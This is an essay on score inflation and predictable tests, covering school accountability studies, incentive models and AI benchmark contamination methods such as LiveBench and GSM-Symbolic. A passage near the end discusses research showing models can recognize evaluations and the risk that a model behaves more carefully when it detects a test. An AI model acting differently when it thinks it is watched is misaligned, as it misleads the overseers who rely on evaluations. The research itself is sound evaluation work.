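A harder test lowers everyone's score but leaves the ranks the same, apart from chance variation. The authority therefore doesn't need anchor items and can use new items and formats every year. Many university teachers do something similar when they write a new exam each year and grade on a curve.

Barlevy and Neal prove that under certain conditions the bonus leads teachers to put in the amount of effort that is best for society. In their basic model, a pupil's skill at the end of the year is

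a′ = g(a) + t + αe + ε.

Here g(a) is the part that depends on the pupil's starting skill, t is the teacher's effort with the whole class, e is individual tutoring, α is the productivity of tutoring, and ε is luck. A percentile rank is the share of one-to-one contests that the pupil wins against the rest of the group, so we only need to look at one contest. In this contest, two equally skilled pupils have different teachers, and the teacher whose pupil ranks higher wins a prize X.

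If both teachers work equally hard, one of them can raise the chance of winning by αh(0) for each small unit of extra tutoring, where h(0) is the probability density at zero of the difference in the two pupils' luck. The expected reward for that unit is Xαh(0). If a unit of skill is worth R to society, the tutoring is worth Rα. The two are equal when

X = R/h(0).

The test's scale does not appear in the formula because the prize depends only on who ranks higher. The authority must still know how much luck matters, because the prize has to be larger when luck matters more. If the difference in luck follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 units of skill, h(0) is about 0.04. If a unit of skill is worth $20, the prize should be about $500.

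With ranking, the authority no longer has a technical reason to repeat anything from earlier tests. It also doesn't have to defend an equating procedure, which Barlevy and Neal call an obvious target for corruption because outsiders find it hard to verify. Ranking alone does not prevent coaching, because if the authority used the same test every year, teachers could still coach for it and those who coached best would win.

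Barlevy and Neal acknowledge other limits of the scheme. It does nothing about cheating, and it gives teachers no reason to encourage curiosity or creativity if the test can't rank pupils on them. An entirely new test may also be less reliable than one made of pretested items. Neal expects much of this error to average out over a teacher's many pupils. This works for errors that differ from pupil to pupil, but not when the new test happens to match what a whole class studied.

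### Separate tests for rewards and trends

Ranks can't show whether a school system is improving, because nobody's rank changes if every pupil learns 10 percent more. Barlevy and Neal therefore recommend a separate test, with no consequences for anyone, to track achievement over time. This test can repeat items and keep a stable format, because teachers gain nothing by coaching for it. NAEP, which reuses items over several rounds and gives no student a score, already works much like this.

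Neal goes further and argues that no single test can do both jobs well. Reliable measurement over time depends on repeated items, pretesting and detailed guidelines for item writers, which all make a test predictable. Pretesting, for example, favors formats that have worked before, so item writers keep using them. Neal thinks hiding the guidelines helps little, because people can work them out from past tests.

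Neal applies the argument to a proposal by the economist Eric Hanushek, who wanted to draw each year's test at random from a large and varied item bank. If the developers pretest every item and follow strict guidelines, they can compare results across years, but test-preparation companies will soon work out the guidelines. Allowing any format and banning pretesting makes coaching much harder, but then the results can only rank pupils who took the same form. A large item bank therefore doesn't remove the conflict between using a test to set rewards and using it to track trends.

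Coaching does less harm when a test is used only to select people. Neal accepts that the GRE may still rank applicants well if the ablest learn the tricks as easily as everyone else. The applicants waste some time and money, but only once, whereas pupils whose teachers coach for a test lose lessons year after year.

The main objections to a separate test are practical. Koretz and Béguin note that suitable tests are often unavailable, that they may cover somewhat different material, and that pupils may not try hard when nothing depends on the result. Low effort distorts trends less than comparisons at a single point in time, because its effect mostly cancels out if effort stays constant. Scores on high-stakes tests typically rise faster than scores on low-stakes tests of the same subject, but Neal concedes that differences in content weaken this evidence, so coaching may not explain the whole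 gap.

An AI benchmark would be hard to keep free of stakes, because developers can advertise any score that customers notice. But AI evaluators can also measure trends in a way that schools cannot.

### Old models as anchors

In principle, as raschmeas.info notes, the anchor between two forms can be a person instead of an item. This rarely works in schools, because pupils learn between tests. But a stored AI model stays the same as long as nobody changes its weights, and it can't have trained on items written after its training ended. An evaluator can therefore replace every item and give the new form to both old and new models.

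Suppose an old model solves 60 percent of last year's form and 54 percent of this year's. The new form is then about 0.25 logits harder on the Rasch scale, and a new model that solves 70 percent of it would probably have solved about 75 percent of last year's. An evaluator should use several old models to link the forms, since any one of them may be unusually weak in the topics of the new items. These models should cover a range of ability, because a model that fails almost every new item provides little information about how hard the items are.

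The old scores must come from items outside the old model's training data, or the new form will look harder than it is. Testing a new model on an old, published form has the same weakness, since the new model may have been trained on it. The safest comparison is to test both models on the new form alone.

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach. Its 1,000 questions cover mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions, and a program can check all the answers. Each update replaces about a sixth of the questions, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, so the whole set should turn over in about six months. The organizers keep the newest questions private for a month. They also limit the leaderboard to 40 to 50 models and run all of them on the roughly 200 new questions each month, which requires at most 10,000 answers, compared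 with 50,000 for a complete rerun.

After two updates, the models that stayed on the leaderboard throughout scored about 1.2 percent lower on average, so the questions had become harder. Without the reruns, a new model would have looked slightly worse than an equally good old one. The ranking barely changed, with a correlation above 0.997 between successive versions, but this is weaker evidence of stability than it seems because those versions shared most of their questions. The first update added 90 questions to the original 910, and the second replaced 132 of 1,000.

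Epoch AI's *LiveBench* notes that comparisons within a release are fair because each release has a fixed set of tasks. Inspect Evals' *LiveBench*, a page in a UK government collection of AI tests, still described the six-month refresh in 2026. It lets users choose a release by date, so they can test any two models on the same questions.

Even with the same questions, the testing software can change the scores. When Inspect Evals ran GPT-4o mini on LiveBench's August 2024 release, it scored 17.9 percent in mathematics, against 39.3 percent in LiveBench's own records. The maintainers found no obvious fault in the scoring and noted the small number of mathematics questions (232), but a gap of 21 points is too large to be chance. The overall scores differed by 3 points, more than the change in difficulty over two updates. An evaluator who reruns old models should therefore use the same software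 for all of them.

LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, keeps its old problems and records the date of each one. Evaluators can then use only problems that appeared after a model's training data ended, as systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench* explains. To compare an old model with a new one, they use problems too recent to be in either model's training data. This takes little work, but the number of usable problems shrinks with every new model unless somebody adds more. The sixth release was still the latest in July 2026, and it has no usable problems for a model whose training data extend past its newest one.

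### Using each question once

ArxivRollBench replaces all its questions every six months. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?*, took the idea from the one-time pad, an encryption method that uses each secret key only once. A program turns recent papers from the preprint site arXiv into four-option multiple-choice questions, which ask for the right order of shuffled sentences, the sentences missing from a passage, or the passage that comes next. The researchers test the models, publish the questions so that others can check the results, and mark the set as expired.

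The questions stay private until the test, but the papers they come from are public before then. A model trained on those papers has in effect been trained on the answers. Each edition is therefore a fresh test only for models whose training data end before its papers appeared.

Liang and colleagues also wanted to measure how far public benchmarks overstate each model's ability. If a model scores *p* on a public benchmark and *c* on a private one in the same field, the relative gap is

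2(p − c)/(p + c),

which is the difference divided by the average of the two scores. With 60 percent on the public test and 40 percent on the private one, the gap is 0.4. Their "rugged score" is the average gap over matched pairs of benchmarks plus a similar term for benchmarks without a counterpart. Among 14 models, it ranged from 0.48 to 1.41, and Liang and colleagues concluded that some models' results were overestimated by more than 100 percent.

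The table shows the five highest and two lowest rugged scores, with each model's range of accuracy across eight fields on the sentence-ordering task.

| Model | Rugged score | Accuracy on sentence ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.41 | 18–22% |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.27 | 3–7% |
| Phi-1 | 1.21 | 5–8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.14 | 6–10% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.07 | 18–20% |
| Phi-2 | 0.62 | 23–25% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.48 | 29–34% |

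In every field, the five models with the highest rugged scores did worse than the 25 percent expected from random guessing. Trouble with the answer format can explain this more easily than lack of skill can. The researchers cut off each response at 50 tokens, or about 40 words, and counted only exact matches, so a model that began with an explanation could fail every question. These failures would then raise its rugged score, as if its results on the public benchmarks were inflated.

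Even without this problem, the public and private tests have no common anchor. Putting sentences in order may be harder than answering an ordinary exam question. The rugged scores are therefore weak evidence of how much any model's public results are inflated, although the single-use questions still protect well against memorization.

Comparisons between editions are also limited. Liang and colleagues note that a rugged score based on accuracy is comparable only between models tested on the same benchmarks. A version based on ranks can be compared across editions, but only for the same set of models. Ranks stay comparable when the form changes for the same reason as in Barlevy and Neal's scheme, and they also cannot show whether models as a whole have improved. Measuring progress requires running the old models on each new edition.

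The researchers checked how much chance affects the questions by generating one set 32 times from the same papers. A small Llama model's accuracy had a standard deviation of less than 1 point across these versions. This doesn't measure how much the difficulty changes when the papers change. EvalScope, a toolkit for testing models, includes an edition labeled 2026a with 40 to 51 questions per field and task in the parts it lists. A score of 40 percent on 50 questions has a standard error of about 7 points, so only averages over many fields can show small changes.

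Benchmarks that need original questions from experts tend to be smaller still. First Proof tests AI on research-level mathematics and released its second batch of ten problems in 2026. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reported that the best model got six or seven basically right. With ten problems, the standard error is about 15 percentage points, so a modest change in score from one batch to the next could be due to chance, better models or easier problems.

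Writing questions for larger benchmarks can cost far more than running models on them. Replacing a sixth of 1,000 questions every month takes 2,000 new questions a year. At $3,000 each, the upper end of the usual range for educational tests, they would cost $6 million. LiveBench avoids most of this expense because many of its questions are quick to generate. For one task, a program takes the abstracts of new papers and adds spelling mistakes for the model to correct. But questions from the same program share a template, so developers can train a model for next month's questions without having seen any of them.

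## What must change from one test to the next

New York used new questions in its state mathematics tests in the late 2000s, but scores rose much faster than other measures of learning. The state released every question after a single use, as Koretz notes, so teachers gained little by drilling pupils on last year's answers. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports that the average eighth-grade score rose nearly seven times as much in the program's first three years as the state's NAEP score did over the four years spanning that period. The state's education commissioner and the chancellor of its Board of Regents publicly called the results misleading and promised to make the tests less predictable.

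### Gains that appear on only one test

Researchers usually look for score inflation by comparing a high-stakes test with an audit test, a second test of the same subject that schools have little reason to prepare for. If pupils have learned more mathematics, they should do better on both.

Koretz, Linn, Dunbar and Shepard carried out the first such study in 1991. *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique by Richard Phelps, a testing researcher who rejects the study's conclusions, describes its design. A large urban school district had used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and then switched to another. In 1990, the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools and compared the results with the district's scores on the new one. They concluded that the new test overstated third-graders' mathematics achievement by half a school year. Teachers in the district felt strong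 pressure to raise scores but did not face the formal sanctions that later became common.

Kentucky introduced formal sanctions and rewards for schools in the early 1990s. Its tests relied mostly on written answers and practical tasks, which many people expected to be harder to coach than multiple choice. The legislature also required the tests to reflect the NAEP frameworks, which set out what NAEP covers, so NAEP was an unusually fair comparison.

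After two years, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on Kentucky's state test and not at all on NAEP. A gain of that size would move an average pupil ahead of about 77 percent of the pupils tested at the start. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) reports that after three years, mathematics gains in the fourth and eighth grades were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP.

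Kentucky's teachers had a similar impression. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) found in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* that teachers attributed their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

Kentucky's pupils may have made real improvements later. Their fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose significantly between 1994 and 1998, according to *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999). Some people had suspected that schools produced the rise by excluding more pupils with disabilities, but a researcher who estimated how the excluded pupils would have scored found that the gain was as large as first reported. This later gain doesn't explain the earlier gap, since state scores had soared before NAEP scores rose. It does show that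 a testing program can inflate scores without preventing pupils from learning.

Such gaps are common but not universal. Some studies found gains on state tests two to six times as large as those on NAEP, while in other states scores on the two tests moved together. Specialists still consider the problem serious. In *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, a chapter in a standard reference work, Ho and Polikoff (2025) list score inflation among the common unintended effects of holding schools accountable for scores. They also consider it well established that validity evidence from low-stakes conditions is not enough to justify using a test for high stakes.

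### How a new question can be predictable

Even if pupils cannot know the questions in advance, their teachers can work out what the questions will be like. Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz studied this in 2013 by examining how often New York and Massachusetts mathematics tests from 2006 to 2008 covered each of the state's standards, the official statements of what pupils should learn. Over the three years, New York's eighth-grade test covered only 58 percent of the state's standards, while Massachusetts's covered 90 percent.

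Those percentages understate the problem, because some standards came up far more often than others. In four years, New York tested an eighth-grade algebra standard about the angles formed when a line crosses parallel lines six times, but never tested one about expressing numerical information in arithmetic, algebra and graphs. Nothing in the curriculum indicated that the angles mattered more. In eighth-grade English, about 12 percent of the points over five years were for interpreting characters, plot and setting, while about 2 percent were for judging whether the information and ideas in a text are valid and accurate.

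Questions on a single standard were often alike too. One of New York's most frequently tested eighth-grade standards required pupils to apply percentages to taxes, discounts, interest, tips and similar cases. The state wrote 12 questions for it in five years, and 11 followed one of two templates. Both templates gave a starting amount and a percentage, and pupils had to find that percentage of the amount. In the longer template, they also had to add the result to the starting amount or subtract it.

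A question of this type might describe a $40 coat at 15 percent off. The pupil multiplies to get the $6 discount and, if the task is to find the new price, subtracts to get $34. Koretz points out that a teacher could train pupils to do this mechanically by looking for words such as "total" and "new." But if the pupil has to find the original price from the sale price of $34, the same routine might lead them to add 15 percent and answer $39.10, instead of dividing by 0.85 to get $40. Both questions are new to the pupil and both concern discounts, but only the second requires the pupil to understand what the percentage refers to.

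Questions on scientific notation, which writes large numbers with powers of ten, were almost as easy to anticipate. New York used five in four years, and four of them listed four numbers and asked for the largest. A pupil could pick the number with the largest exponent and, in a tie, the one with the largest number in front, without knowing what an exponent is. This rule would not help the pupil decide whether 3 × 10⁵ is larger than 450,000.

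Holcombe and colleagues call such features the representation of the content. A question about the slope of a line can use words, an equation or a graph, and a graph can show a line that rises, falls or stays level. If every test shows a rising line, teachers can leave out the other cases. To prevent this, a testing program has to vary the representation as well as the topic and the numbers.

Pupils' results suggest that schools respond to these patterns. In 2014, Jennings and Bearak found larger gains on standards that had carried more weight in earlier tests. Jennings, Bearak and Koretz found that the gap between racial groups on New York's mathematics tests narrowed mainly because Black and Hispanic pupils improved on the standards the state tested predictably. The state's overall figures may therefore have exaggerated progress most for the pupils accountability was especially meant to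 help.

Reallocation alone could explain these gains, but evidence about near-copies bears more directly on coaching. Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless reported in 2004 that people generally did better on close variants of a problem they had practiced than on problems with similar content presented less similarly. Changing a few numbers therefore removes only part of the advantage of practice.

### Why test makers repeat themselves

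Keeping questions similar from year to year has practical advantages. Adapting an old question is cheaper and quicker than inventing one, and teachers and parents may protest if an important test contains surprises. Koretz had heard officials raise this concern when discussing the design of new tests. Similar questions also make it possible to link scores between years more precisely.

For these reasons, test makers have deliberately tried to keep questions similar from one test to the next. ETS developed models for generating questions that are equivalent in content and difficulty. Smarter Balanced, a group of states that built tests for the Common Core school standards, wrote task models to keep questions consistent across writers and years. Koretz objects that such methods make the estimates more precise but sometimes badly misleading.

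Kentucky's early tests were much less uniform. They included a few performance events, which were extended practical tasks. Pupils could easily remember these tasks, so the state could not safely repeat them to link one year's test to the next, a process called equating. FairTest's *Equating Was Real Problem With Kentucky Performance Events* reports that the state's former testing contractor said Kentucky stopped counting the tasks in school ratings because of equating. The contractor said they were as reliable, question for question, as the written ones.

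Koretz proposes three changes for programs that want less predictable tests. First, they should define what the scores are supposed to mean in more detail than a list of standards provides. Second, they should vary the content they sample. Third, they should vary incidental features such as diagrams, wording and scoring details. Measurement specialists have studied the benefits of keeping tests similar far more than the drawbacks, so it is still uncertain how much variation is enough.

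### Cheating, content and other explanations

A gap between scores on two tests does not show what caused it. Phelps believes that researchers have blamed pressure and coaching for a problem that lax security and cheating explain better. The argument starts from reports by John Cannell, a West Virginia physician who found in 1987 that elementary pupils in every state were scoring above the national average on commercial tests. School districts bought these tests and ran them without outside supervision. Teachers could look at the questions beforehand, and a district could use the same form year after year and score the tests itself.

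Phelps notes that nearly all of these tests had no formal consequences for pupils or schools, while the tests with consequences usually had tighter security. On this view, the Lake Wobegon results, named after a fictional town where all the children are above average, are evidence of problems with careless administration rather than with high stakes.

To test this, Phelps calculated how far each state's scores exceeded the national median and then subtracted the state's advantage on NAEP. Wisconsin, for example, scored 20.3 points above the median but 14 points above average on NAEP, which left 6.3 points of apparent inflation. The table shows the averages for states with different practices.

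| Practice | States | Apparent inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated items | 12 | 9.3 points |
| Did not rotate items | 9 | 10.0 points |
| Tight security | 6 | 8.9 points |
| Moderate security | 5 | 9.7 points |
| Lax security | 12 | 10.6 points |

These differences are small, but in the direction Cannell and Phelps would expect. When Phelps analyzed several factors together for 20 states, rotation appeared to raise inflation by 0.57 points, with a standard error of 2.94. The 95 percent range runs from a reduction of about 6 points to an increase of about 7, so we can't tell from this analysis whether rotation helped. High stakes were associated with 6.5 points less inflation, but this result was not statistically significant at the usual level.

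The data have other weaknesses, some of which Phelps acknowledges. A state might have described the security of one test when the inflated scores came from another. South Carolina, for instance, rotated most questions each year on one of its own tests but not on the commercial test in Cannell's data. Phelps also found that apparent inflation was highest in states with low NAEP scores. Part of that relationship could be an artifact, because the calculation of inflation subtracts each state's NAEP advantage. If a state did badly on NAEP by chance, its apparent inflation would be larger.

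Cannell's evidence shows that people may inflate scores when the only reward is good publicity. This fits Koretz's view that pressure matters more than formal sanctions. But it also means researchers can't rule out cheating just because a test has no official stakes. Phelps objects that the 1991 study ignored cheating, and outsiders cannot easily check whether any occurred because the researchers never identified the district or the tests.

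Phelps also doubts that coaching works well enough to produce large gaps. A 1990 review of SAT preparation courses found average effects of 0.09 standard deviations on the verbal section and 0.16 on mathematics, far less than Kentucky's 0.75 in reading. Koretz and colleagues reply that preparation in schools is a different process. They also consider the SAT studies weaker, because applicants who pay for a course may differ from those who don't, and researchers must adjust for this statistically. Most studies of inflation in schools compare the same pupils or equivalent groups. Still, given the SAT figures, a short course in test-taking tricks seems unlikely to explain the Kentucky results unless teachers also made wider changes to what they taught.

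Other critics say that scores on two tests can diverge because the tests cover different material. RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000) contrasted large gains on a Texas state test with much smaller gains on NAEP. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* replied that we should expect pupils to improve more on a test that follows their curriculum than on a general one. A commentary in Nonpartisan Education Review raised a related objection to a later study of a Texas test and the commercial Stanford test. That study relied on an older content comparison in which shared standards accounted for only 61 percent of the items.

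Kentucky is the best answer to this objection, because state law required its test to follow NAEP's frameworks. Texas and the 1991 district are less clear cases. Phelps points out that a district's textbooks and curriculum can change in four years, so pupils might do worse on the old test because their schools had sensibly stopped teaching some of its content. Pupils may also have made less effort on a test that didn't count.

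Part of this dispute is about what a mathematics score should mean. Koretz imagines an employer near Washington who hires young people from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia and expects the same mathematical skills from all of them, even if their school standards differ. If a score reports only on one state's standards, a lack of progress on other material is not inflation. But a rise in scores without progress in other important mathematics would mislead this employer, however closely the test follows the standards.

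Comparing whole tests can therefore show that a gain does not carry over, but it cannot show how much of the difference comes from coaching, reallocation, cheating, content or effort. Comparing questions within one test rules out some of these causes. Lower effort on a second test cannot explain why New York's pupils improved most on heavily tested standards, and a teacher who altered answer sheets would have no obvious reason to favor those standards.

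### Audit items inside the test

Koretz and Béguin proposed building this comparison into the test. Most questions would follow the usual patterns, and a few audit items would measure the same subject in ways that practicing those patterns would not prepare pupils for. If the ordinary questions on the Pythagorean theorem always use triangles with whole-number sides, an audit item could allow a calculator and ask for the hypotenuse of a right triangle with shorter sides of 4 and 7. Memorizing the ratio 3:4:5 would not help pupils find the answer, which is √65, or about 8.06.

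The difference in performance between the two kinds of items does not directly measure inflation, because the audit items may be harder. The three New York pilots therefore checked whether the difference was larger where earlier research had found more test preparation. The most important group was "bubble students," who had scored just below the proficiency mark the year before. Schools gain most from moving these students above that mark. Earlier studies had found that bubble students made extra progress on tests used to judge schools, but not on low-stakes tests.

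Suppose that bubble students get 68 percent of ordinary items and 50 percent of audit items right, while otherwise similar students get 74 and 62 percent. The bubble students score 18 points lower on the audit items, and the others score 12 points lower. The 12-point drop could reflect ordinary differences in difficulty between the two sets of items. The bubble students' extra 6-point drop is what we would expect if teachers had prepared them more intensively for the usual questions.

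The pilots used state mathematics tests in grades 4, 7 and 8 in 2011 and 2012. To choose the audit items, the researchers compared New York's standards with those of NAEP and Massachusetts. They also arranged the state's past questions by standard and year to find recurring omissions and formats.

One pilot put six audit items into separate trial forms, which the state was using to try out new questions. The samples were small, and pupils may not have tried hard. Another put up to four audit items on the forms of the real test, which reached many more pupils but gave each of them very few audit items. In the third, New York had independently lengthened its tests and added questions on standards it had never tested before, and the researchers treated these as audit items. This gave them large samples of pupils and items, but questions on neglected standards mainly detect reallocation. They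 can't show whether pupils had learned tricks for the familiar questions.

In many of the comparisons, the audit items worked as expected, and the gap between ordinary and audit items was related to bubble status, school poverty and other factors associated with test preparation. Some comparisons found no such relationship. Koretz and colleagues argue that the designs made effects hard to detect, which is a reasonable explanation for at least some of the failures. For example, if coaching added 12 points to ordinary items but only one of four audit items avoided the patterns that teachers had coached, the average gap would be 3 points.

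The pilots are encouraging evidence that audit items can detect inflation, but they were not designed to measure how much there was. A state could not yet use such items to correct each school's score. It would also have to keep changing them, since an audit item that appeared in the same style every year would become predictable too.

### Rewriting problems for language models

AI evaluators make a similar comparison when they test a model on a published problem and on a rewritten version or a new problem like it. If the model does much better on the published one, its developers may have trained it on that problem or on others of the same type.

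An early example is GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems modelled on GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write the problems without help from language models and matched them to the originals on measures such as the number of steps and how many people could solve them. Some models scored up to about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems word for word tended to have larger drops, though this accounted for only part of the variation.

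GSM1k deliberately kept GSM8K's style, so it was much better at detecting memorized problems than practice with that style. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Scores varied between versions and generally fell when the numbers changed. In a separate test, they added a statement that seemed relevant but had no effect on the answer, and some scores fell by up to 65 percent.

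In one of these problems, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 because the smaller kiwis still count, but some models subtracted five. Ordinary school problems require nearly every number they include, and a model can score well by relying on that incidental pattern. The detail about size breaks the pattern without changing the required arithmetic, much as an audit item does.

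In *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), researchers rewrote each of 279 difficult competition problems in two ways, one that preserved the method of solution and one that made it fail. On the versions that needed a different method, OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower than on the originals, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13 points lower. Sometimes a model applied the old method without checking whether it still worked. But some of these problems were also harder than the originals, so inflation cannot account for the whole drop. School researchers face the same difficulty when an audit test covers different material.

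Changing only the surface details of a problem can greatly lower a model's score. In *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), Gulati, Miranda and colleagues altered the variables and constants in problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 41.9 percent of the original problems and scored 19.6 points lower on the altered ones. Because the altered problems should have been about as hard, this drop is stronger evidence of memorization than a drop on problems that need a new method.

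All of these models are now far behind the best available, so the figures are weak evidence of how current models would do. The comparisons are still useful because they show which changes to a test can reveal which kinds of preparation.

| What the evaluator changes | Example | What a lower score may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Names and numbers | New constants in a Putnam problem | Memorized problems or answers |
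| Presentation | An irrelevant detail about small kiwis | Reliance on the usual style of question |
| Method needed | A condition that makes the old solution fail | Applying a familiar method without checking it |
| Topic | A standard that earlier tests left out | Reallocation |

An evaluator who generates a million versions of one template will learn a lot about memorization but almost nothing about topics the template leaves out. A drop in scores on new items is evidence that the old scores were inflated only if the evaluator also has an independent check on difficulty, such as the human solution rates used for GSM1k. A small or absent drop does not prove broad skill.

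### Recognizing a test by its style

An AI model can also tell from the prompt that a new question is a test. Benchmark problems tend to have tidy instructions, complete information and a single correct answer, while real users often leave things out or change their minds. Safety tests may describe suspiciously convenient opportunities to misbehave.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models notice such differences in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that, given one random test and one random real case, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. The human comparison group scored 0.92, so people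 could notice the clues too.

Recognizing a test may not matter much for arithmetic, because knowing that a problem is a test doesn't provide the answer. It matters more when evaluators want to know how a model will behave, for example whether it will follow a harmful instruction or hide a mistake. If a model behaves more carefully whenever it recognizes a test, its score would overstate how carefully it behaves in ordinary use. The study showed that models could recognize tests, but it did not show that they changed their behavior as a result.

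Replacing the items would not correct such a score if the new ones had the same tidy style. Evaluators could make tests harder to recognize by basing them on real conversations and working files, with the usual errors and irrelevant material left in. Before relying on the results, they could check whether a model or a person can still tell the tests from ordinary use.

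## When an unpredictable test changes what an optimizer does

An unpredictable test stops people from preparing only for the questions they expect. They may prepare for everything instead, or decide that studying is no longer worth the effort. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) compares this to policing roads. If a city with few police officers announces where they are, drivers will slow down there and speed everywhere else. If it keeps the locations secret, drivers will slow down everywhere when the risk of a fine is high enough, and nowhere when it is too low.

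### Roads, police and exam topics

In Lazear's model of testing, the topics of a course are the roads and the questions are the police. A course has *n* topics, and the test has *m* questions, each on a different topic. Learning a topic costs the pupil V, and failing to answer a question costs K. If the teacher announces the questions, the pupil learns the tested topics as long as V < K, and ignores the others. If the questions are secret, each topic has a chance of m/n of appearing, so the pupil learns everything if

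V < (m/n)K

and nothing otherwise.

Suppose a course has 100 topics, the test covers 20 of them, and mastering a tested topic is worth 10 to a pupil. If the pupil doesn't know which topics will be tested, mastering a topic is worth only 2 on average, because it has a one-in-five chance of appearing.

| Cost of learning a topic | Topics learned, announced test | Topics learned, secret test |
|---|---|---|
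| 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

The teacher could also choose something in between, publishing a list of 39 topics and secretly drawing the 20 questions from it. If each topic takes 5 units of effort to learn, the pupil would learn all 39, because each would have a 51 percent chance of appearing and learning it would be worth slightly more than 5. The California Highway Patrol did something similar on the July 4 weekend of 2004, when it announced that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80. Alternatively, the teacher could make each tested topic worth more. Above 25, the pupil would learn all 100 topics for a secret test, even at 5 units of effort each.

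In practice, some topics take more effort to learn than others, and some pupils need more effort to learn them. Lazear gives an example with 100 topics, 10 questions, a penalty of 0.5 and levels of effort that range from 0 to 1. If high levels are the most common, pupils learn an average of 2.5 topics for an announced test and 0.25 for a secret one. If low levels are the most common, they learn 7.5 topics for the announced test and 9.75 for the secret one. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006), the published version of the model, likewise recommends telling pupils exactly what the test requires if learning is hard for them, and being vaguer with abler pupils. Many teachers already do this. Young children get a list of the ten words in Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may know only the general subject of an exam.

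The same reasoning gives some support to public AI benchmarks, which Truong and colleagues note have given researchers shared goals. A laboratory may work on a capability that is expensive to develop if it knows a public benchmark will measure that capability, but not if the test is secret and probably won't measure it.

The model ignores coaching and assumes that pupils who prepare for a topic really learn it, so in this respect it is too favorable to announced tests. It also assumes that learning one topic doesn't make another easier, which Lazear acknowledges is unrealistic, since algebra helps with calculus.

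The pupil in this model cares only about the average payoff, so uncertainty has no effect of its own. A secret test of 20 topics worth 10 each leads to the same choices as an announced test of all 100 topics worth 2 each. The secret test is better for pupils who learn with little effort because it gives every topic some weight.

### Randomizing the weights of two tasks

Uncertainty itself affects people who are risk-averse, meaning they would accept a lower average payoff in exchange for a more certain one. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, studied an employee with two tasks. The employer wants a balance between them and can measure performance on both, with some error. One task is easier for the employee, but only the employee knows which.

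If the employer pays the same rate for both tasks, the employee works only on the easier one. An employer who knew which task the employee found harder could pay more for it. An employer who doesn't know can't solve the problem by offering a choice of pay schemes, because a scheme that pays extra for one task most attracts people who find that task easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of transparent schemes, in which pay rises linearly with measured performance, gets both types of employee to work on both tasks.

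Their alternative is to toss a coin. One task will earn a rate of β and the other a lower rate of kβ, but the employee has to do the work before finding out which is which. An employee who has worked on only one task may end up with very little, and can insure against this by working on both. Suppose the harder task costs λ times as much effort, and let *r* measure the employee's risk aversion. If the employee works on both tasks, the gap between the two efforts is

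e₁ − e₂ = ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)].

The gap shrinks as risk aversion grows. The table shows the employee's choices when the harder task takes 20 percent more effort, the task picked by a coin toss pays a rate of 1, and the other pays nothing.

| Risk aversion (*r*) | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
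| 20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

With no risk aversion, the employee does exactly what a transparent scheme paying 0.5 for each task would produce, and ignores the harder one.

A risk-averse employee will want higher average pay in return for the uncertainty of the coin toss. Ederer and colleagues show that a transparent scheme is better for the employer unless three conditions hold. The employer must not know which task is easier, the employee must be risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, and the employer's need for balance must outweigh the difference in difficulty. Even then, the coin toss isn't always better. It does best when the tasks are nearly equally hard for the employee, when risk aversion is strong, and when errors in measuring performance are small or affect both tasks alike.

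These results come from comparing only fairly simple pay schemes. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a complicated enough transparent scheme could provide the same incentives more cheaply, but they argue that people would find it hard to understand.

Truong and colleagues apply the model to leaderboards that combine several metrics with secret weights. One of the conditions seems realistic, since developers probably know better than the benchmark's designers which metrics are easy to improve. It is less clear that developers are risk-averse.

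### Random decisions near a pass mark

Randomness can also discourage gaming by people who don't mind risk, if the test has a pass mark. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies people who can pay to look better qualified without becoming so, such as applicants who raise their admissions test scores through coaching.

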